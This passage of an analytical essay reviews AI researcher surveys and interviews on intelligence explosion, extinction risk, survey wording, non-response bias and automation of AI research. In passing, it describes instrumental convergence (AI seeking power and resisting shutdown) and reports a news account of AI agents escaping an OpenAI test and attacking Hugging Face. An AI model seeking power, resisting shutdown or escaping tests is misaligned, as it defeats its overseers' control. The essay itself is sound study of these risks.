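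The answers are compatible, but quoting just one can make researchers look much more or much less convinced. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used the term "intelligence explosion" for AI quickly becoming vastly superior to humans, for which the median answer was 10 percent, and called explosive progress "possible but improbable". A writer who cites the question about the argument instead can report from the same survey that researchers considered an intelligence explosion about as likely as not.

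The medians hardly moved in seven years, even though the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance moved from 2061 to 2047 between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. This may be reasonable, because all three questions concern what happens once machines can do the work, and researchers can expect that day sooner without changing their opinion about what follows. But "about even" is also the middle option on the scale, and a convenient choice for someone who has never thought about the matter. The median could therefore have come out the same three times whether researchers had settled views or none.

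### Speed and danger

The argument that AI Impacts presented is only about speed. Accidents, loss of control and machines with the wrong goals are not part of it. A researcher who hopes for faster medical progress could call it "quite likely" and be glad, so agreeing with it doesn't show that a researcher fears an intelligence explosion.

AI Impacts asked about danger separately. In 2016, respondents assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median probability was 20 percent for an extremely good outcome, 25 percent for a good one, 20 percent for a neutral one, 10 percent for a bad one, and 5 percent for an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" one. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts repeated this question and added more direct ones about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

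| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

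The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. In 2023, one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 percent or more.

The third probability in the table should be no higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. But different people answered the two questions, and those who read about losing control gave higher numbers in both 2022 and 2023. Mentioning loss of control probably made a particular disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair if 5 and 10 percent count as roughly the same.

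Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question about AI advances rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in the survey of December 2024. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The median can double when just a few people in every hundred move from 5 percent to 10, because many people choose round numbers and nearly half of the respondents had already answered 10 percent or more in 2023. The share who answered 10 percent or more was between 41 and 51 percent in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51 percent across all wordings in 2024.

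The most recent answers are also very spread out. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a median of 10 percent, with a 25th percentile of 1 percent and a 75th percentile of 25 percent. Hanania takes these figures as proof that the field can't agree on anything. That is a little too strong, because researchers who answer 1 percent and 25 percent disagree a great deal about how likely a catastrophe is, but neither group calls it impossible. Even among the 68 percent of respondents in 2023 who thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extinction or something comparable at least a 5 percent chance.

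None of these extinction questions refers to an intelligence explosion. A respondent who gives 10 percent might be thinking of such an explosion, of a slow loss of control over decades, or of a virus that somebody engineered with an AI system's help. Multiplying the chance of an explosion by the chance of extinction would be wrong, because nobody asked how likely extinction would be if an explosion happened.

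Other answers from 2023 suggest which parts of the case for danger researchers accept. AI Impacts asked about eleven traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have by 2043. Of the respondents, 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the median answer fell below an even chance. A separate question summarised Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Over half of the respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, though they could think so without expecting AI progress to accelerate.

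A much smaller poll did connect self-improvement with danger. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026. The survey's definition of recursive self-improvement allowed some human intervention. Thirty percent of respondents found it very plausible that a system capable of this could be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 percent found it somewhat plausible, and only 8 percent found it not at all plausible.

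These figures are higher than anything from AI Impacts, but "somewhat plausible" is a weak commitment and "major risk" could mean many things short of extinction. The poll also followed a summer of alarming news. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that in July AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked the company Hugging Face, and that in September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. With 103 respondents and no earlier poll for comparison, the poll can't show how much of the concern was new. In the same poll, 26 percent said that recursive self-improvement already existed. Presumably they meant something like AI that writes code for its successor, since an intelligence explosion would have been widely noticed.

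### How much the wording matters

A framing effect occurs when the wording of a question, rather than its content, changes people's answers. AI Impacts tested for such effects by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had the largest effect on the forecast dates. One group gave dates for HLMI, which is defined by tasks. Another estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Each date below is the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance.

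| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. They may also have pictured more physical work, or thought about what employers would adopt, though they were told to think about what would be feasible.

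The difference matters for an explosion because the loop requires machines that can do AI research. In 2016, respondents put a 50 percent chance on machines doing every task within 45 years. But for machines that could replace AI researchers, the median was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America. These answers are inconsistent, because "every task" includes the tasks in AI research. Perhaps people find it much harder to imagine a machine that does their own job than an abstract one that can do everything. If so, many respondents hadn't pictured very clearly the moment that "two years after HLMI" refers to.

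The form of the answer also had a large effect on forecasts of the same event. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability of HLMI, such as 50 percent. It asked the other half for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, such as 20. The two methods should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 answers to the first implied a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 17 years, while answers to the second implied 34 years. The earlier surveys showed the same effect. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so AI Impacts averages the two.

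*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analysis on the AI Impacts website, also combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations. It puts the chance of full automation at 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. Those dates are too far apart to be of much use for planning, but they represent the answers better than the single year 2047 does.

Wording can have a far greater effect on estimates of small probabilities. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates in different ways about the size of existential risks from AI. Grace and colleagues report that estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. That is close to the gap between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. Without such examples, someone asked for a percentage may write 5 to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out"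 and never think of writing 0.0001.

So the 5 and 10 percent in AI Impacts' surveys may also just be a way of saying "unlikely". AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the extinction figures by pointing out that every respondent who completed the 2023 survey was asked two of four versions of the question, and that the four medians were close together. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on exactly how the disaster is described, but it doesn't answer the worry that Karger's result raises. Example odds change how people use the scale, whereas the four versions differed only in the event they described.

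Grace and colleagues give a better reply, which is that AI researchers work with numbers and this may protect them to some extent. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so more reflection might not lower them. But people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. AI Impacts could easily test whether example odds change researchers' answers by showing them to half of the respondents in its next survey.

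A survey's wording can mislead its readers as well as the people who answer it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular panel of AI experts and asked them about a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first reported that the experts gave this scenario a 23 percent probability, then corrected the claim after criticism. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled this scenario. An expert could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid.

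The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, included more concrete questions about the pace of progress. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed at least 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, expected this by 2028, and the public by 2037. These questions avoid the vagueness of "dramatically increase", but they concern how fast AI will improve, not whether AI will cause that improvement, so any of the three groups could be right without an intelligence explosion.

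### The case for using the answers anyway

Grace and colleagues admit most of this. They say that their respondents are experts in AI but, as far as they know, have no special skill at forecasting, and that large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of any particular number. They still think the answers are worth having, because decisions about AI depend on guesses about the future, careful or not, and people who know the technology and have watched it develop can guess better than most. They want their results used alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and professional forecasts.

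They also argue that an average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. This works when people's errors cancel out. A framing effect pushes a whole group the same way, so adding another thousand respondents would only measure the same bias more precisely. Averaging over two framings helps somewhat, but the correct answer needn't lie between them.

This problem affects comparisons over time much less, since a bias that stays the same can't explain a change. In 2022 the combined forecast for HLMI was 37 years. A year later, even the question format that produces late dates gave only 34. Whichever format is closer to the truth, researchers clearly expected HLMI sooner than they had before. The later survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

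In the same series, AI Impacts' respondents placed HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and about 18 years away at the end of 2024. The expected wait fell by about 27 years in roughly eight years, as one would expect if respondents were reacting to events. This also weakens the old complaint that forecasters place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this tendency as a "moving horizon", but warns that the data behind it are limited.

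Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared shorter-term forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public, but still underestimated progress. This supports Grace and colleagues' claim that familiarity with the technology helps people forecast it. It would be rash to raise the 20 percent for explosive progress because of these underestimates, since the forecasters were extending trends they could see, and explosive progress after HLMI would be a break in the trend.

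## Who answers the surveys, and how well do they know the argument?

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15 percent. The results are skewed if the people who responded differ in opinion from those who did not, a problem called non-response bias.

### How large could the bias be?

Suppose that 40 percent of respondents are "concerned", meaning that they give at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. (The share in 2023 was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question.) Suppose also that concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. For every 1,000 people invited, the numbers would be:

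| | Invited | Response rate | Replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 250 | 24% | 60 |
| Not concerned | 750 | 12% | 90 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |

Concerned researchers sent 60 of the 150 replies, or 40 percent, but they make up only 25 percent of the field. If they were half as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be 57 percent. In general, if s is the share of respondents who are concerned, and concerned people are k times as likely to reply, the true share p is

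$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

The response rate doesn't appear in this formula, but it limits how large or small k can be. In the example, 850 people didn't respond. The true share would be 6 percent if none of them were concerned and 91 percent if all of them were. With a 70 percent response rate, these limits would be 28 and 58 percent.

The median of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome is sensitive to modest differences in response rates. In 2023, 57.8 percent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If these people were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as other researchers, they would be slightly less than half of the field, and the true median would be below 5 percent.

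### What AI Impacts checked

The organisers tried to prevent this kind of bias. Their invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, though it included some of their names and links to earlier surveys. They sent at least four reminders and offered each participant $50, after the paid group in a pilot responded at a substantially higher rate.

They also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited, women 66 percent, people with at least 1,000 citations 69 percent, and people in Asia 84 percent. Some of these gaps are as large as the 1.4 in the calculation above, but they affect the results only if the groups have different opinions. The median estimate for extinction was 5 percent in both industry and academia. It was 10 percent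 among researchers who had studied in Asia, so more replies from them would probably have made researchers look more worried overall.

The missing industry researchers may matter more for questions about an intelligence explosion than for questions about extinction. Some of them work at frontier labs, where they can see how much AI speeds up AI research. Although they agree with academics about extinction, they may not agree about the speed-up.

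None of these comparisons measures the opinions of people who did not respond. AI Impacts argues indirectly, from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent. Someone who has barely considered a danger is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given the subject a great deal of thought. Even if all of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, 53 percent of the remaining respondents must have done so too.

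This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the median. It is weaker evidence that sceptics didn't stay away, because sceptics who ignored the email are missing from every subgroup, including the people who have barely thought about the issue. AI Impacts reports that about 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, adding them would lower the share who put it at 5 percent or more from 57.8 to about 49 percent. Some of them must have left for other reasons, so the real effect is probably smaller.

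In 2024 the organisers added a link that let people explain why they were declining, but only 12 people used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they expected such research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems", and they wanted to prevent this. People with these reasons are probably less worried about extinction than most, so their absence would make the field look more worried than it is. But 12 people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such refusals are.

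Bias could also affect forecasts of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers might expect an explosion sooner without being more afraid of it.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the questions, but he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and he wanted funders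 to pay for research that did.

His complaint about the assumption is only partly right for the extinction questions. Respondents had to assume HLMI when answering the question about long-run outcomes, but not when answering the three more direct questions about extinction, which had medians of 5 or 10 percent. The complaint applies better to the questions about an explosion, because two of them are about what would happen after HLMI and the third starts with AI systems that already do nearly all research. A researcher who thinks HLMI will never exist could answer "20 percent" and still be certain that no explosion will happen.

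Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts adds in its FAQ that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. These are reasonable defences of the questions, but they don't remove the effect of refusals like Dietterich's. He mentioned "previous years", so he evidently knew the earlier surveys, and anyone who knows them can recognise the topic even from a vague invitation.

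Other critics did respond. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction". The respondents Grace and colleagues thank by name include Michael Littman, who had told Kruel that the chance of extinction by AI was essentially zero. They also include Bart Selman and Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher who warns publicly about the danger. The sample therefore includes well-informed people on both sides, but we can't tell from these names whether it includes them in the right proportions.

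Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, had a more ordinary reason for not responding. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email, and the low response rate among highly cited researchers fits her guess. She also pointed out that the organisers hadn't invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate among the people who were invited wouldn't fix that omission.

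### Do respondents know the argument?

Most respondents to the 2023 survey had not studied the subject. Only 7.6 percent said they had thought a great deal about when something like HLMI would arrive. Respondents judged the intelligence explosion argument after reading a two-sentence explanation of it, so some of those who called it about as likely right as wrong were probably new to it.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field measured how well researchers know the case for danger. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his own LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from the fellowship that supported his work. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics,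 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety.

Field asked respondents how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an AI system reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown. It is central to the case for danger because it explains how a system with a harmless-sounding goal could resist its owners. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, though Field's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had "heard of" it. The table below gives the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

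| Concept | Unfamiliar |
| --- | --- |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI that pursues what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

The last two rows call for some caution, because people can know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of these researchers do roughly that at work, yet 43 percent were unfamiliar with the term. Similarly, 63 percent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, so at least some of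 those unfamiliar with the term had accepted its main conclusion.

In Field's most quoted result, 77 percent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (his abstract rounds this to 78 percent). Even if every safety researcher in the sample agreed, about three-quarters of the other respondents must have agreed too, so the safety researchers don't explain the high figure. Non-response bias may have raised it, because Field's consent form told people the survey was about AI safety before they began. But if people who agreed were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would still be 63 percent.

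Agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks doesn't commit a respondent to much. In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Given these percentages, around one respondent in five must have said both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that the risks are overstated. Those answers are compatible, but together they express little alarm. In the written comments, one respondent called unethical corporations a more pressing risk than evil AI, and another pointed to slow harms such as growing inequality. None of the nine statements Field asked about mentioned self-improvement, so agreeing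 with them did not mean endorsing the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### Does knowing the argument cause concern?

Respondents who knew the safety concepts better tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

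The link is weaker than his conclusion makes it sound. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. The groups are also small, since only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, and 15 percent of them is about four people. The safety researchers, most of whom came from one fellowship, knew the concepts better than the others and were far less likely to call the risks overstated. A handful of them could produce much of a correlation this weak.

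AI Impacts found a similar link in its much larger sample. In 2023, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave extinction or similar disempowerment a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. But on the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, both groups gave an extremely bad outcome a median of 5 percent, and those who had thought more gave an extremely good outcome a higher median (15 percent against 10). Grace and colleagues also print a table in which 71 percent of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome over 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought less. The table is probably wrong, because those two groups would then include almost everyone in the survey who gave such an answer, leaving hardly any among the people in between.

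A real link between knowing the argument and being worried could still arise in several ways. One doctoral student might read about instrumental convergence for a seminar and become worried. Another might already be worried by the news and read about it to find out more. A third might take a job at a safety organisation because it pays well, then pick up the vocabulary and opinions from her colleagues. All three would tell Field that they know the concept well and that the risks aren't overstated, but only the first became worried by learning the argument. People who find the argument unconvincing may also stop reading and forget the terms, which would make sceptics look more ignorant than they were when they made up their minds.

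A one-time survey can't tell these students apart. An experiment could, by giving the argument to randomly chosen researchers who haven't seen it, although the short texts in Field's survey had no clear effect. Ignorance of the argument can't fully explain scepticism. Littman had discussed it in detail with Kruel and rejected it, while many people who had barely thought about the danger gave it a 5 percent chance.

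### The choice of group

Survey results differ most between different groups of respondents. In February 2026, before a summit on existential security, the organisers asked attendees, who were prominent people in AI safety and related fields, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Of these attendees, 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question before the event began.

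| Group | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The questions differed. The summit's question covered every cause of extinction, not just AI, and some attendees said they considered disempowerment much more likely than extinction. The Harvard audience chose from ranges and answered a slightly different question, more than two years after the AI researchers did. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The lowest answer at the summit was 5 percent, the same as the researchers' median.

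Familiarity with the argument can't easily explain the order of the groups either, because people who work on existential risk presumably know the argument better than a university audience, yet they gave lower numbers. A simpler explanation is that people who already fear AI are more likely to attend an event about its dangers.

Both events drew people with a particular interest in the danger, so neither would have been representative of AI researchers even if everyone there had responded. AI Impacts invited people based on where they had published, regardless of their opinions. Its survey, with a 15 percent response rate, is therefore a better guide to the field than a survey answered by everyone at the summit would be.

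## What do researchers say about AI that automates AI research?

Interviews are better than surveys at showing why researchers think an intelligence explosion is likely or unlikely. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, who had run the survey on safety concepts, and his colleagues Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI that automates AI research. AI systems were already helping to write code at the labs by then, so many of the researchers could draw on their own work as well as on Good's argument.

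### The 25 interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 (14 percent) agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or at non-profits. All were anonymous by default.

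These methods favour people who already find the subject interesting. People found by searching for "intelligence explosion" have usually written about it, and one of the workshops was on models that improve themselves. The interviewers tried to compensate by asking for the names of people who would disagree, and they don't claim to have found consensus. Their interviews are a good record of why researchers hold a view, but a poor guide to how common it is.

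The definitions matter too. Field and colleagues' paper describes an intelligence explosion in two ways, one that includes exponential growth and another that includes "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". A researcher could easily accept the first and reject the second, because growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. The paper also defines automation broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. A good coding assistant arguably does that already. Field and colleagues adapted this from a stricter definition, which required AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company.

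Field read the transcripts and labelled the themes himself. He then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sort people into overall positions, giving it one transcript at a time. No second person labelled the themes independently, so there is no measure of how often another reader would have agreed. One discrepancy suggests that this matters. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected labs to keep their most capable research systems increasingly for internal use, but according to the main text, only 20 people gave a clear answer and half of those expected it. The counts are best treated as approximate.

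### Fear without an explosion

| View | Interviewees (of 25) |
| --- | --- |
| Automated AI research is one of the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| It would amplify all the other risks from AI | 18 |
| AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it | 17 |
| Some doubt about explosive growth | 16 |
| Clear dismissal of recursive self-improvement | 2 |

Since 20 and 16 add up to 36, at least 11 of the 25 must have both called automated research one of the most severe risks and doubted that it would lead to explosive growth. These views are compatible because the main worries don't require an explosion. If AI made research at one lab three times faster for two years, and progress then returned to its old pace, that would not be an explosion. But regulators and the people who defend computer networks would have had only two years to deal with six years of advances.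 Six interviewees also worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lasting lead, which could happen without an explosion too.

The number of doubters also depends on a lenient standard. One sceptical remark anywhere in an hour of conversation was enough, and the interviewers had asked each person directly whether they were sceptical of parts of the idea. Even someone who expects an explosion might answer that a shortage of chips could delay it. To count as dismissing recursive self-improvement, by contrast, a person had to reject the premise. (Elsewhere in the paper, all but one of the interviewees accept that autonomous improvement is possible, so even the figure of two isn't certain.)

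In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay about the interviews, Field (2026) says the dispute is over the word "recursive". His interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development, but disagreed about whether, and how soon, the improvements would build on each other in a runaway process.

The figure of 20 also comes from a question about how worried people were about automated research "compared to other AI risks", so someone who considers all AI risks small could still have put this one at the top. The interviews are good evidence that these 25 people took automated research seriously, but they don't show that most of them expected an intelligence explosion.

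### How much faster?

Two smaller studies examined more precisely how automation would affect the pace of research. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. All eight expected AI to automate mainly engineering tasks, such as writing and debugging code, over the next five years. Two expected AI agents to write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description. Two others expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit. The remaining four were in between.

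Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson, examines what would follow full automation of AI research. In March 2024 they asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each person at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much intellectual labour, but its computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

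| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | Time it would take with the copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years |
| | 10 years | 4–5 years |
| | 30 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 3 years | Under 4 months |
| | 10 years | 3–4 years |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year |
| | 10 years | 1–2 years |

Even the most optimistic researcher thought that 900 times the labour would make progress only 20 times as fast, and the most cautious researcher's estimate started at one and a half times. The main reason was limited computing power. Researchers have to train a model to test a new training method, and one interviewee said that experiments were already waiting for machines. More labour could give each experiment a better design and fewer bugs. It could also allow more ideas to be tested on small models first, but some methods only work on large ones.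 Training on human feedback, for example, improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2.

The estimates also differ on whether progress would speed up or slow down over time, which matters more for an explosion than the average speed does. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take under four months. The next seven years' worth would take roughly three years, only about twice the normal pace, so the burst would soon fade. Researcher 5 expected the first three years' worth to take a year and the next seven years' worth to take at most one more, so progress would speed up as it went on. These were quick guesses with very wide margins, but they show that two people can agree that automation would make research several times faster and still disagree about whether an explosion would follow.

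Leibowich and his co-authors found their interviewees through professional networks and consider them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. If these interviewees expected computing power to hold back a workforce 900 times as large, more sceptical researchers would presumably expect it to matter at least as much. One interviewee was relieved that others had pointed out this limit, "because the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying". That person apparently took the danger seriously and was counting on a shortage of chips to prevent it.

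### Data, ideas and gradual change

Computing power was also the limit that people mentioned most often in Field and colleagues' interviews. Eleven people mentioned it, and five mentioned data. One lab researcher thought that data would determine how far self-improvement could go and saw no other obvious limit. Robotics researchers, for instance, have to collect data by moving machines around in the real world, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

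Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. The student added that a model trained on past work tends to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part would be rejecting the bad ones. One of Owen's participants gave an example of why rejecting bad ideas is hard. If an AI agent tries a new design and reports failure, the researcher can't tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake.

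Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains the most detailed reply. The company concedes that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. But it argues that breakthroughs come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It supports this with results from its own research:

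- **A fixed goal.** Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its best model made the program about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.
- **An open problem.** Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
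- **The next step.** Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A model from November 2025 made the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and one from April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time.

The first two results are strong evidence that AI can now pursue a research goal that somebody else has set. Only the third tests judgement about what to do next, and it is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the person had gone wrong and had another copy of Claude judge which suggestion was better. The improvement over time is more informative than the comparison with people, since every model faced the same moments. But the test covers the next step in a project, while the student was talking about ideas that change the direction of a field.

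Anthropic also argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, but that doesn't follow. If choosing problems is 5 percent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can be at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous gain, but it would happen only once. Further acceleration would require AI to take over some of the remaining 5 percent, or people to get better at it.

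A few interviewees doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion because they expected gradual change. One researcher at a frontier lab objected to the idea that self-improvement isn't happening today and will suddenly start working one day. Another thought AI might well automate AI research soon without it being a big deal. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has made a related argument about the world outside the labs. In Cotra's summary (Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*), the makers of products such as self-driving cars have to learn from failures in real conditions, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

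Narayanan's argument is stronger for cars than for software that improves other software, because a lab can test such software on its own computers. Gradual automation can still produce a sudden change of pace. If AI instantly does 90 percent of the work, research can be up to 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent, up to 100 times. Automating the last few tasks can speed up research far more than automating the first few, so years of steady, unremarkable automation are weak evidence that the last stage will be unremarkable too. A shortage of computing power could still keep the pace well below these limits.

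### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, set out the sceptical case at length in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) quoted and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

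Chollet first denied that general intelligence exists. He argued that octopuses and humans are each specialized for their own way of life, and that neither could get far in the other's body. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds without any patterns, in which a coin that has landed heads a million times is as likely as ever to land tails. In our world, patterns tend to continue, so some methods work on far more problems than others. Human intelligence, for example, evolved on Earth but also enabled people to walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky is clearly right about this, because if the theorem ruled out machines much more capable than people, it would also rule out people much more capable than chimpanzees.

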